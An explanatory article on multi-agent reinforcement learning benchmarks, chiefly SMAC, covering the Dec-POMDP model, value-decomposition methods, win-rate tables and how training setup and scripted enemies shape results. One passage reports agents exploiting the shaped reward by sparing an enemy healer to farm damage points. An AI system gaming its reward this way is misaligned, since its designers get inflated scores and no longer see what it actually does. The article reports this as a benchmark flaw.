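# SMAC, Hanabi and MAgent: what multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks measure

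## What a multi-agent benchmark specifies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes actions in an environment and receives an *observation* of that environment and a number called the *reward*. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and in most current work the policy is a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a single game or battle. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into the same environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

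Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are environments with fixed rules that anyone can download and run. SMAC, Hanabi and MAgent are widely used benchmarks.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, in which a team of two to 27 units from the video game StarCraft II fights an army controlled by the game's own script. Each unit on the team is a separate agent with a limited field of view.

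Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and share a small supply of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test of whether agents can work out what their partners know and intend.

MAgent is a grid world where very large populations of agents hunt prey, compete for food or fight in armies. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) built it to hold up to a million agents on one GPU server.

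All three still serve as reference points. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a team-combat benchmark and compared it with sixteen existing ones, including SMAC, Hanabi and a later version of MAgent.

Multi-agent researchers had few common tests and wanted more. Samvelyan and colleagues complained that most papers on cooperative learning used one-off toy problems, and that some authors tuned the problem to the algorithm they were proposing. Research on single agents already had shared Atari games and simulated robots, and had made great progress with them. But a benchmark has to specify more than the environment. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) found that a third of the 75 papers it reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported quite different results for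 the same algorithm on the same SMAC map, even where the game version and training time matched.

### The formal model of a team

The usual model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team that shares one reward while each member sees only part of the situation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple:

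$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

An example shows what each symbol means. Two robots must lift a crate together. The crate is on either the left or the right shelf, the robots cannot communicate, and each has an unreliable camera. They have time to look once and lift once.

- $I$ is the set of agents: robot 1 and robot 2.
- $S$ is the set of states: crate on the left, crate on the right, or finished. An episode starts with the crate on either shelf with equal probability.
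- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$: look, grab left, grab right. The agents act at the same moment, and their choices together form a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after that joint action. While both robots look, the crate stays where it is; any grab finishes the task.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the team's single reward: 10 if both grab at the shelf with the crate, −5 for any other grab, and 0 otherwise.
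- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive: here "left" or "right".
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. Each camera names the correct shelf 80% of the time, independently of the other.
- $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps: 2.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In a task with a fixed end it can simply be 1.

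An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after the history $h_i$ of that agent's own actions and observations. The policies of all the agents make up a joint policy $\pi$, and the team's aim is to maximise its expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

If both robots look once and then grab wherever their own camera pointed, both cameras are correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so $J$ = 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 5 = 4.6. A single controller that read both cameras and steered both robots would send them to the correct shelf 80% of the time, for a value of 7. Acting on separate observations therefore lowers the value by 2.4. Two robots that ignored their cameras and always grabbed left would still average 2.5, so a positive score doesn't prove that agents are using what they see.

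Checking every joint policy quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With two steps, each robot has three possible observation histories (nothing yet, "left", "right") and therefore 3³ = 27 deterministic policies, which makes 729 pairs. With five steps, each robot has 31 histories, and there are roughly 4 × 10²⁹ pairs. This is why researchers are interested in learning methods, which look for a good joint policy without checking them all.

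### When rewards differ

If each agent has its own reward function $R_i$ instead of the shared $R$, and everything else stays the same, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) treats a team with shared payoffs as a special case of such a game. If the two robots belonged to rival firms that each wanted the crate, the single objective $J$ would be replaced by $J_1$ and $J_2$, and robot 1's best policy would depend on what robot 2 did.

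The new benchmark of Hawili and colleagues is a game of this type between two teams. The winning team receives +1, the losing team −1, and a draw gives both 0. The game is zero-sum because one team's gain is always the other's loss. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria (pairs of policies from which neither player gains by changing policy alone), but a player can use its policy from any of them and keep the same worst-case guarantee. Bard and colleagues contrast this with Hanabi, since cooperative games offer no such guarantee.

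SMAC is a Dec-POMDP, even though its battles have two sides, because the enemy army follows a script and is therefore part of the transition function $T$ rather than the set of agents $I$. Hanabi is also a Dec-POMDP. MAgent's games are stochastic games with separate rewards, because rewards go to the particular agents involved in an event, such as an attack.

### Why several learners are harder than one

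Each agent learns while the others are also learning, so its environment keeps changing. Suppose that early in training, robot 2 still grabs a shelf at random after looking. If robot 1 acts on what its camera shows, the pair averages 1. Once robot 2 has learned to act on its own camera too, the same behaviour by robot 1 gives the pair an average of 4.6, even though the crate, shelves and cameras haven't changed. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, and it can prevent simple methods from ever converging.

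It can also push learners away from the best solution. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, included an old two-player game in which one agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the entry where they cross:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 & 5 \\ -30 & 7 & 0 \\ 11 & -30 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

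The best outcome, 11, is in the bottom row. But while the partner is still choosing columns at random, the bottom row averages about −6.3 and the top row about 3.7. An agent that learns from those early averages will stop choosing the bottom row, which it needs to reach 11.

A shared reward also creates a *credit assignment* problem, because it doesn't show which agents earned it. The two robots fail 36% of the time when each follows its own camera. In eight out of nine of those failures, only one camera was wrong, so the other robot did what it should have done and still received −5. In a battle with 27 units, it is much harder to tell from the team's reward which units helped.

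The last difficulty is that agents trained separately may fail to coordinate, even when learning goes perfectly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe two players who each choose one of ten identical levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Two agents that train together will settle on a lever, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another pair may settle on the seventh. Both joint policies are optimal, but an agent from one pair scores nothing with an agent from the other. A shared but partly arbitrary way of acting, such as always choosing the fourth lever or driving on the left, is called a *convention*. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that learn in separate training runs to swerve left or right, and then crash half the time when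 they meet.

### How agents train, and with whom

Most work on cooperative tasks makes learning easier by using *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Training may use every agent's information and the true state of the game, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. In the crate example, the training program could use data on which shelf was correct, but the robots never could.

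Two algorithms from this family come up constantly in SMAC research. Value decomposition networks, or VDN, give each agent an estimate $Q_i$ of how good an action is after its own history, and train these estimates so that their sum matches the value of the joint action to the team:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

After training, each agent picks the action with its highest $Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so the individually best actions together still form the best joint action under the model. Neither method can represent every task. Amato notes that QMIX should struggle where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment.

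In *parameter sharing*, many agents run copies of one neural network, which trains on the experience of all of them. The copies can still behave differently, because they observe different things and because designers often give the network an identity number for each agent. Parameter sharing saves a great deal of computation, and MAgent relies on it to reach its largest populations. The agents in a population of a million may therefore not have learned their behavior independently.

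*Self-play* means training or testing agents with copies of themselves, or with the partners they trained with. *Cross-play* means pairing agents that trained separately and scoring the result. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions for two players. The self-play score of a joint policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$. For two separately trained joint policies $\pi$ and $\rho$, whose superscripts mark the seat each agent takes, the cross-play score is

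$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)\right]$$

Researchers run the training several times and record the score of every pairing in a square table. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the average cross-play score. A large gap between the two suggests that the agents rely on private conventions. For the ten levers, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is about 0.1.

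"Separately trained" agents nearly always come from running one program with different random seeds, though ideally different people would write the code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates the results, using a cooperative game called Yokai. They built 22 variants of one training program and kept the 11 that did well in self-play. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. This suggests that small differences in code matter little, but every variant used the same learning algorithm, so agents could still do worse with partners trained by a different kind of algorithm.

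### The designer's choices

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to make six choices. Four of them fill in the tuple:

- How many agents take part. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each already have almost ten million.
- What they see. If every agent can observe the full state, the task becomes far easier to solve, and agents have less reason to infer anything from each other's behaviour.
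- What they can do, which includes whether they can talk. Hanabi has no free channel for messages, and a hint uses up a turn as well as a token.
- How they are rewarded. A designer can pay agents only for the final result or also for progress along the way, which speeds up learning but builds in the designer's idea of what progress looks like.

The other two choices are not part of the Dec-POMDP tuple, and papers are often vaguer about them. One is whether the agents play with or against scripted bots, their training partners, agents they haven't trained with, or people. The same game can be an easy test or a very hard one depending on this choice. It matters in competitive games too. Hawili and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated football game that trained against a frozen earlier agent, learned to beat it, and then played poorly against the game's built-in bot.

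Finally, a benchmark specifies how to score the agents and on which tasks. Gorsane and colleagues went back to the original SMAC data, in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a common sort of selection in published papers, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

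## How a SMAC battle works

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy one another. They call the economic and strategic side *macromanagement*, and the fine control of individual units in a fight *micromanagement*. SMAC keeps only the micromanagement, so both armies are already on the map when a battle starts. A human player sees what the whole army sees and commands all of it, but in SMAC each unit has its own agent, which makes decisions based on what is near that unit.

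### One battle from start to finish

Take the scenario 5m_vs_6m. Learning agents control five marines, which are basic infantry with rifles, and the game controls six.

The starting positions are the same in every episode, according to the scenario list in *JaxMARL* (2023), a later reimplementation of several multi-agent environments. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), an open-source imitation of SMAC, includes a similar battle of ten marines against eleven, which gives an idea of the layout. Its map is 32 by 32 squares, and the centres of the two armies start 14 squares apart.

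Each agent sees only what is within nine squares of its own marine, and the armies start too far apart for it to see an enemy. For every living unit in range, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield (extra protection that some units have) and, where armies are mixed, the unit type. It also knows its own health. Dead units and units out of range both appear as zeros, so an agent can't tell whether a missing teammate has died or walked away. SMAC can also supply the last actions of nearby teammates, but Samvelyan and colleagues left these out of their experiments, so a marine had to work out from the enemies' falling health which of them its neighbours were shooting at.

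During training, the algorithm also receives the position and health of every unit on the map, the time until each allied weapon can fire again, and the last action of every agent. The agents do not have access to this information once training is over.

At each step, an agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a particular enemy. Dead units have a "no-op" action that does nothing. In 5m_vs_6m, which has six enemies, this gives 12 actions: four moves, six attacks, stop and no-op. Across all scenarios, the number ranges from 7 with one enemy to 70 with 64. Only some actions are legal at any moment. An agent can attack only enemies within six squares, and because it can see further than it can shoot, it has to learn to approach before it fires. This limit also stops agents from relying on a standard StarCraft order that sends a unit across the map to fight whatever it meets.

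All the agents choose their actions at the same time. The game then runs for eight game steps, or about half a second of game time, before they choose again.

StarCraft units normally return fire without an order. SMAC turns this off for the allied units so that agents have to discover tactics for themselves. A marine whose agent never chooses to attack will stand still until it dies. The enemy marines still fire automatically.

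Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy as StarCraft II's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level, but Michalski and colleagues suspected that it was much simpler. On three maps, they fixed the random seed, used agents that acted at random, and changed the difficulty level. The enemy units behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player from the game, and still nothing changed. They concluded that a script in the map file gives the enemy units only one order, which is to march to a certain point, usually where the allied team starts, and attack anything on the way. The rest is automatic targeting, so the enemy never plans or adapts. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) explains that a StarCraft II unit without a specific target attacks the closest enemy. *JaxMARL* points out that SMAC's enemy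 also often fails to chase units that run away.

The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The main score is the *win rate*, the share of battles the team wins. A win counts the same whether one marine survives or five.

### The fourteen scenarios

Most scenario names abbreviate the armies. In 3s5z, for example, each side has three stalkers and five zealots, and in 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines face 30.

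Symmetric scenarios, which give both sides the same units, are interesting mainly when one type of unit is especially effective against another. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while zealots fight at close quarters and beat stalkers if they can reach them. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) describes what agents learned in an earlier version of such a battle, with two stalkers and three zealots on each side. In the team trained with QMIX, the zealots blocked the enemy zealots while the stalkers fired from safety. The team trained with VDN ran to the left and attacked whatever came into range.

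In asymmetric scenarios, the enemy has more units, sometimes only one more. In 5m_vs_6m, five marines face six. In MMM2, a mixed force of ten, including a flying healer called a medivac, faces twelve units of the same types.

The designers call the remaining type "micro-trick" scenarios because winning depends on a particular tactic. In 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers face five zealots and would lose a straightforward fight, so they have to *kite* the zealots, making them give chase while staying far enough ahead to take little or no damage. A stalker shoots, retreats while its weapon recovers, and shoots again. The team must keep this up for at least 100 steps, or about 50 seconds of game time, so the reward for a good start arrives late. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn this tactic, although agents without memory did fine on 3s5z.

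In the corridor scenario, six zealots fight 24 zerglings, which are fast but fragile, and win by surrounding their opponents. The zealots need to stand side by side across a narrow passage so that the zerglings can't get behind them. This tactic is hard to find by trial and error because one zealot in the right place achieves very little if the others are elsewhere.

2c_vs_64zg is difficult for another reason. It has only two agents, each controlling a colossus (a large walking machine), but they face 64 zerglings, so each agent has 64 possible targets to learn about.

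### Focus fire and overkill

A marine with 3 hit points left does as much damage per shot as a healthy one, so it is better to kill one enemy than to wound five. Good players use *focus fire*, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. They also try to avoid *overkill*, which is damage beyond what is needed to kill the enemy.

Five marines attacking one enemy marine need eight shots to kill it. A StarCraft II marine has 45 hit points and does 6 damage per shot, so seven shots do only 42 damage. Michalski and colleagues use these values in their example of a marine-like unit. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016) gives 40 hit points, but for the original StarCraft.

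In the first volley, all five marines hit the target for a total of 30 damage, which leaves it with 15 hit points. Three more shots will kill it, so if all five marines fire at it again, two shots are wasted. With better coordination, three marines would finish off the target while the other two started on the next enemy, which would then have 33 hit points instead of 45.

These savings add up over a whole battle. If the five marines always fire at the same target, they need two volleys to kill each enemy and twelve to kill all six. If they waste no shots, they need 48, which is ten volleys. Enemies keep shooting until they die, so a shorter battle also means less damage to the team. Suppose that both sides fire at the same rate and every enemy shot hits a living marine. In the twelve-volley battle, the enemies fire 42 shots and do 252 damage, which is more than the marines' combined 225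 hit points. In the ten-volley battle, they fire 36 shots and do 216 damage.

This calculation favors the team because it assumes that all five marines stay alive and keep shooting until the end. In a real battle, they also have to protect their wounded. Usunier and colleagues note that human experts could win their scenarios every time by pulling hurt units back and focusing fire properly. The calculation may still help explain why one extra enemy makes 5m_vs_6m so demanding. On this map, Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple script that has the whole team attack the closest enemy until it dies and then the next closest, and it never won.

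The agents can't discuss who should fire at what, but they can see how much health the target has left, and the 2019 agents each had an identity number. Training could lead marines 1, 2 and 3 to finish off a weak target while 4 and 5 switch to another. This would be a convention, like the choice of lever described earlier, because other ways of dividing the marines would work equally well.

### Shaped and sparse rewards

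Agents that begin by acting at random rarely win a difficult battle, so SMAC's default reward is *shaped*, meaning that it is given for progress as well as for victory. At each step, the team receives one point for every point of health or shield it removes from the enemy, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC then scales the rewards so that a team can collect at most about 20 in an episode.

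In 5m_vs_6m, a team can earn up to 530 points: 270 for damage, 60 for kills and 200 for winning. After scaling, a single hit is worth about 0.23 and the victory bonus about 7.5. A team that kills five enemies and then loses to the sixth still gets at least 10.4, more than half of the maximum, although the battle counts as a loss. A team can therefore have a fairly high average reward and a low win rate.

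The shaped reward also creates some odd incentives. It doesn't penalize losing a unit, which is probably why Michalski and colleagues saw their stalkers kite less carefully once only a few zealots were left. In the SMAClite version of MMM2, their agents left the enemy medivac alive until last so that they could damage the units it healed again. This brought their average reward to 24.63, well above the supposed maximum of 20. The trick wouldn't work in the original SMAC, because the code deducts points whenever an enemy recovers health. Michalski and colleagues suspect that this deduction is accidental and could confuse agents by punishing them for something they didn't do.

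SMAC also has a *sparse* reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This matches the win rate much more closely than the shaped reward does, but a team that always loses receives −1 however well it fought, so it has nothing to learn from. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended the shaped reward for all scenarios to keep results comparable.

### How VDN and QMIX divide the team's value

Both kinds of reward go to the team as a whole, which leaves the credit assignment problem described earlier. One approach is to treat the team as a single agent that chooses a joint action. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tried this on two-player maze tasks and found that one player often learned to do nothing. Once the first player had learned something useful, the second player's experiments mostly got in its way and lowered the team's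 reward. They call this the "lazy agent" problem. Another approach, called independent Q-learning (IQL), is to let each agent learn on its own from the team reward, but then each agent receives rewards that it did nothing to cause.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed VDN, in which the team value is the sum $\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, as an alternative to both. After each recorded step, the training program compares the team value it predicted with the reward $r$ that the team received plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the squared error:

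$$\left[r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') - Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\right]^2$$

Training backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network. The agents have no individual rewards, so training adjusts their individual values only to make the sum fit the team's results.

A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so the agents can choose separately. In 5m_vs_6m, this means checking 5 × 12 = 60 values instead of 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions.

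Rashid and colleagues realised that this shortcut doesn't require a sum. QMIX needs only *monotonicity*, the condition that the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

A small neural network, the *mixing network*, combines the individual values into a team value. Its weights are all zero or positive, which guarantees monotonicity. Separate networks compute those weights from the full state of the battle, so how much each agent's value matters can change with the situation. The agents need neither the mixing network nor the full state after training.

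Rashid and colleagues used a two-step game to show what this adds. Agent 1 first chooses between two follow-up games. In one of them, both agents receive 7 whatever they do. In the other, they each pick one of two actions and receive:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best plan is to choose the second game and get 8. VDN can't reproduce this table because it adds the two agents' individual values, and no such sums match all four entries (0, 1, 1 and 8). Its closest fit put the best outcome at 6.51, so it chose the guaranteed 7. QMIX learned the table almost exactly and got 8. It could represent the table because the second action is better for each agent whatever the other does.

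Focus fire can break this condition. Suppose that two marines have enemies A and B in range, and that each enemy has 6 hit points left. If both marines shoot the same enemy, the team earns 16 points before scaling, 6 for the damage and 10 for the kill. If they shoot different enemies, it earns 32:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 32 \\ 32 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

Marine 1 should shoot A if marine 2 shoots B, and B if marine 2 shoots A. VDN and QMIX must both use a single ranking of marine 1's targets, which can't be correct in both cases. Such a team may still learn to split its fire. Agents explore less as training goes on, so most of the data comes to involve the partner's usual choice, and a ranking that suits that choice may work well enough.

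### The 2019 results

Samvelyan and colleagues published SMAC with baseline results. They paused training every 10,000 steps to run 32 test battles with exploration switched off. They trained each algorithm five times on each map and reported the median, so that one unusually good or bad run wouldn't distort the result. Each run took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card. The agents in a team shared one network.

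The table compares VDN and QMIX with IQL and COMA. COMA adjusts policies directly and uses a central network during training to estimate how much each agent contributed. The last column gives the win rate of the simple script that attacks the closest enemy. All figures are percentages.

| Level | Scenario | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
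| Easy | 2s3z | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Easy | 3s5z | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| Easy | 1c3s5z | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| Easy | 10m_vs_11m | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| Hard | 2c_vs_64zg | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| Hard | bane_vs_bane | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| Hard | 5m_vs_6m | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Hard | 3s_vs_5z | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| Super hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Super hard | 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
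| Super hard | 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Super hard | MMM2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Super hard | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difficulty levels came from these results, so "super hard" means hard for the algorithms of 2019. QMIX won more than 95% of its battles on all five easy maps. On the super-hard maps, it made real progress on MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m and almost none on the other three. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that exploration was the main obstacle on many of these maps, since agents seldom find a winning tactic by chance.

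QMIX scored about 65% on average over the 14 maps, and VDN about 53%. Nearly all of this gap comes from 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2. The two were close on most of the other maps, which may help explain how Gorsane and colleagues could make QMIX's lead disappear by choosing six maps.

The script won 90% of its battles on 2s3z and 81% on 1c3s5z, well ahead of IQL and COMA, so a high score on those maps requires little more than shooting at the same enemy. On nine of the 14 maps it never won, even though it could see the whole battlefield.

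Small differences in the table mean little. Each learning algorithm's figure is the highest median from about 25 tests over the last 250,000 training steps, which makes the results look slightly better than they were. Scores also vary by chance. If a team's true win rate is 70%, its score in a single test of 32 battles will typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

Researchers also cannot compare new results directly with these scores. The developers of WhiRL's *SMAC*, the official software, warn that performance varies between versions of StarCraft II, and that the 2019 experiments used version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10. The scores are also out of date. Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) reported that algorithms were close to perfect on SMAC when they introduced a less predictable successor, SMACv2. Researchers still use the original, though no longer only to compare learning algorithms.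 In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent read the source code of SMAC and other benchmarks and write control programs, which matched or beat policies trained by reinforcement learning.

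## What a SMAC win rate shows about cooperation

By 2021, learning agents could win most SMAC battles, even on maps where QMIX had scored close to zero in 2019. Some of this progress had little to do with cooperation. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept QMIX's way of dividing the team's value but improved the training program. They replaced the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights), let agents explore for longer, and tuned these and other settings separately for each map. QMIX then won at least 90% of its battles on all 15 maps tested. On the corridor map, changing the optimiser alone raised the win rate by 100 percentage points.

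Other high scores came from proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an algorithm that researchers had mostly used for single agents. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, but it limits how far one update can move the policy. For an action $a$ after an observation $o$, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

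Here $A$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a marine's attack, which had a probability of 10%, turned out better than expected. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 12%.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested two versions of PPO for teams. Both train the policy alongside a second network that predicts future reward. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), this network receives information about the whole battle, while in independent PPO (IPPO) it receives only the agent's own observations. Neither version uses this network after training.

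The table gives median win rates, in per cent, on six of the harder maps. It has three sets of results for QMIX: the 2019 baseline, the version Yu and colleagues tuned for their comparison, and the version Hu and colleagues tuned map by map.

| Scenario | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, retuned | QMIX, tuned per map | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
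| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 93 | 84 | 83 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 93 | 88 | 84 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

On 6h_vs_8z, QMIX won 3%, 9% or 93% of battles depending on who trained it and how. A SMAC win rate therefore reflects the whole training setup, and it's risky to credit it to the one idea an algorithm is named after. Similarly, VDN won no battles on 27m_vs_30m in 2019 but won all of them with the settings of Hu and colleagues. Across the nine hard and super-hard maps in their comparison, VDN averaged about 90% and QMIX about 94%.

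### What independent learners imply

IPPO's scores surprised researchers because each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, had already found that IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps. It won 90% of its battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 80% on corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps used to test it, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the instability caused by their teammates also learning.

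Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also inferred from IPPO's strong results on hard SMAC maps that those maps don't contain traps caused by *relative overgeneralisation*. Independent learners are prone to this problem, in which an action that is excellent with a cooperating partner looks bad on average because partners are still acting at random. The three-by-three game described earlier contains such a trap, and the researchers confirmed that IPPO can fall into them. One possible reason the SMAC maps lack these traps is that a battle lasts for many steps, so agents can coordinate one after another. For example, a marine can observe that an enemy is losing health and join the attack half a second later.

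Results for QMIX also suggest that SMAC does not often penalize teams for failing to act together at exactly the right moment. Hu and colleagues tested QMIX on a small game that pays 12 if both agents choose the first action and −12 if only one does. QMIX may learn the wrong values in this game and settle for an outcome worth 0. It still had the highest average score in their comparison, ahead of several variants designed to remove this weakness. Those variants should have had an advantage if SMAC often penalized such failures.

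IPPO's success is good evidence that training on most SMAC maps doesn't need a value function that sees the whole battle. One exception is 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 94% of its battles and IPPO won 70%. IPPO's success doesn't show that agents can win without coordinating, because independent learners still observe one another and adapt to what their teammates do. The agents in both IPPO studies also shared one network, so each learned from the experience of all the others.

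A win rate of 100% is also a self-play result, because the agents fight beside the partners they trained with. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disabled one or two randomly chosen allies, and most methods' win rates fell sharply. Some decline is inevitable because the team has fewer units. But Lee and colleagues also trained a team in which random groups of agents regularly lost sight of each other during training and sometimes took actions that disrupted their coordination. With one marine disabled, that team still won 88% of its battles on 8m, a map with eight marines on each side. Since the battle was still winnable, the teams whose win rates fell sharply had probably come to depend on every member playing its usual part.

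### Agents that follow the clock

If nothing in the battle were random, agents with fixed starting positions and a scripted enemy wouldn't have to observe anything. They could find one winning sequence of actions and repeat it every time. Similarly, if the crate in the crate task were always on the left shelf, two robots that always grabbed left would score 10 without looking.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *SMACv2*, tested how close SMAC comes to this. They trained *open-loop* policies, in which each agent received the current time step and its own identity number but no observations of allies or enemies. They also trained *closed-loop* policies, which received the usual observations as well as the time step. In both cases, training could use the full state of the battle. They began with MAPPO, then tried QMIX on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents hadn't completely solved.

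Open-loop agents, which act on the timestep instead of what they observe, did as well with MAPPO as agents with observations on bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z. On 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m (eight marines against nine), they did much worse than agents with observations but still had high win rates. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but open-loop QMIX did well there and on MMM2. There were only four maps on which neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

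These results are striking for agents that can't see the enemy. But two of the maps, 2s3z and 1c3s5z, are the ones the simple 2019 script usually won, so a high win rate there is weak evidence that agents adapt to what is happening around them.

But the open-loop MAPPO agents still had some information about the enemies, because the environment gave them a list of legal actions at each step. An attack is legal only if the target is within range, so an agent could learn to attack whenever possible and otherwise keep moving. Its behaviour would then depend on where the enemies were, even though it received no coordinates. Ellis and colleagues noticed a similar effect in a later experiment, where the list seemed to encourage agents to put a lot of weight on attacks because the program would block any that weren't possible. The open-loop test therefore shows that agents can win with very little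 information, though they had slightly more than the timestep.

The four failures are also hard to interpret. Agents may need observations to win on these maps, but three of the four are super-hard maps where even agents with full observations struggled for years to find a winning tactic. Corridor, for example, could have a fixed winning sequence that training didn't find.

### Predicting values without observations

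Ellis and colleagues tested this another way. They recorded thousands of battles fought by teams they had already trained with QMIX, along with QMIX's estimate of the team's value at each step. They then trained a new network to predict those estimates with some or all of the battle's features set to zero. If the network could predict them well with every feature set to zero, the estimates must have depended mostly on how much time had passed.

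The table shows the typical prediction error (the root-mean-square error) as a percentage of the average value. The new network made some errors even with nothing hidden, which gives a baseline.

| Scenario | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 |
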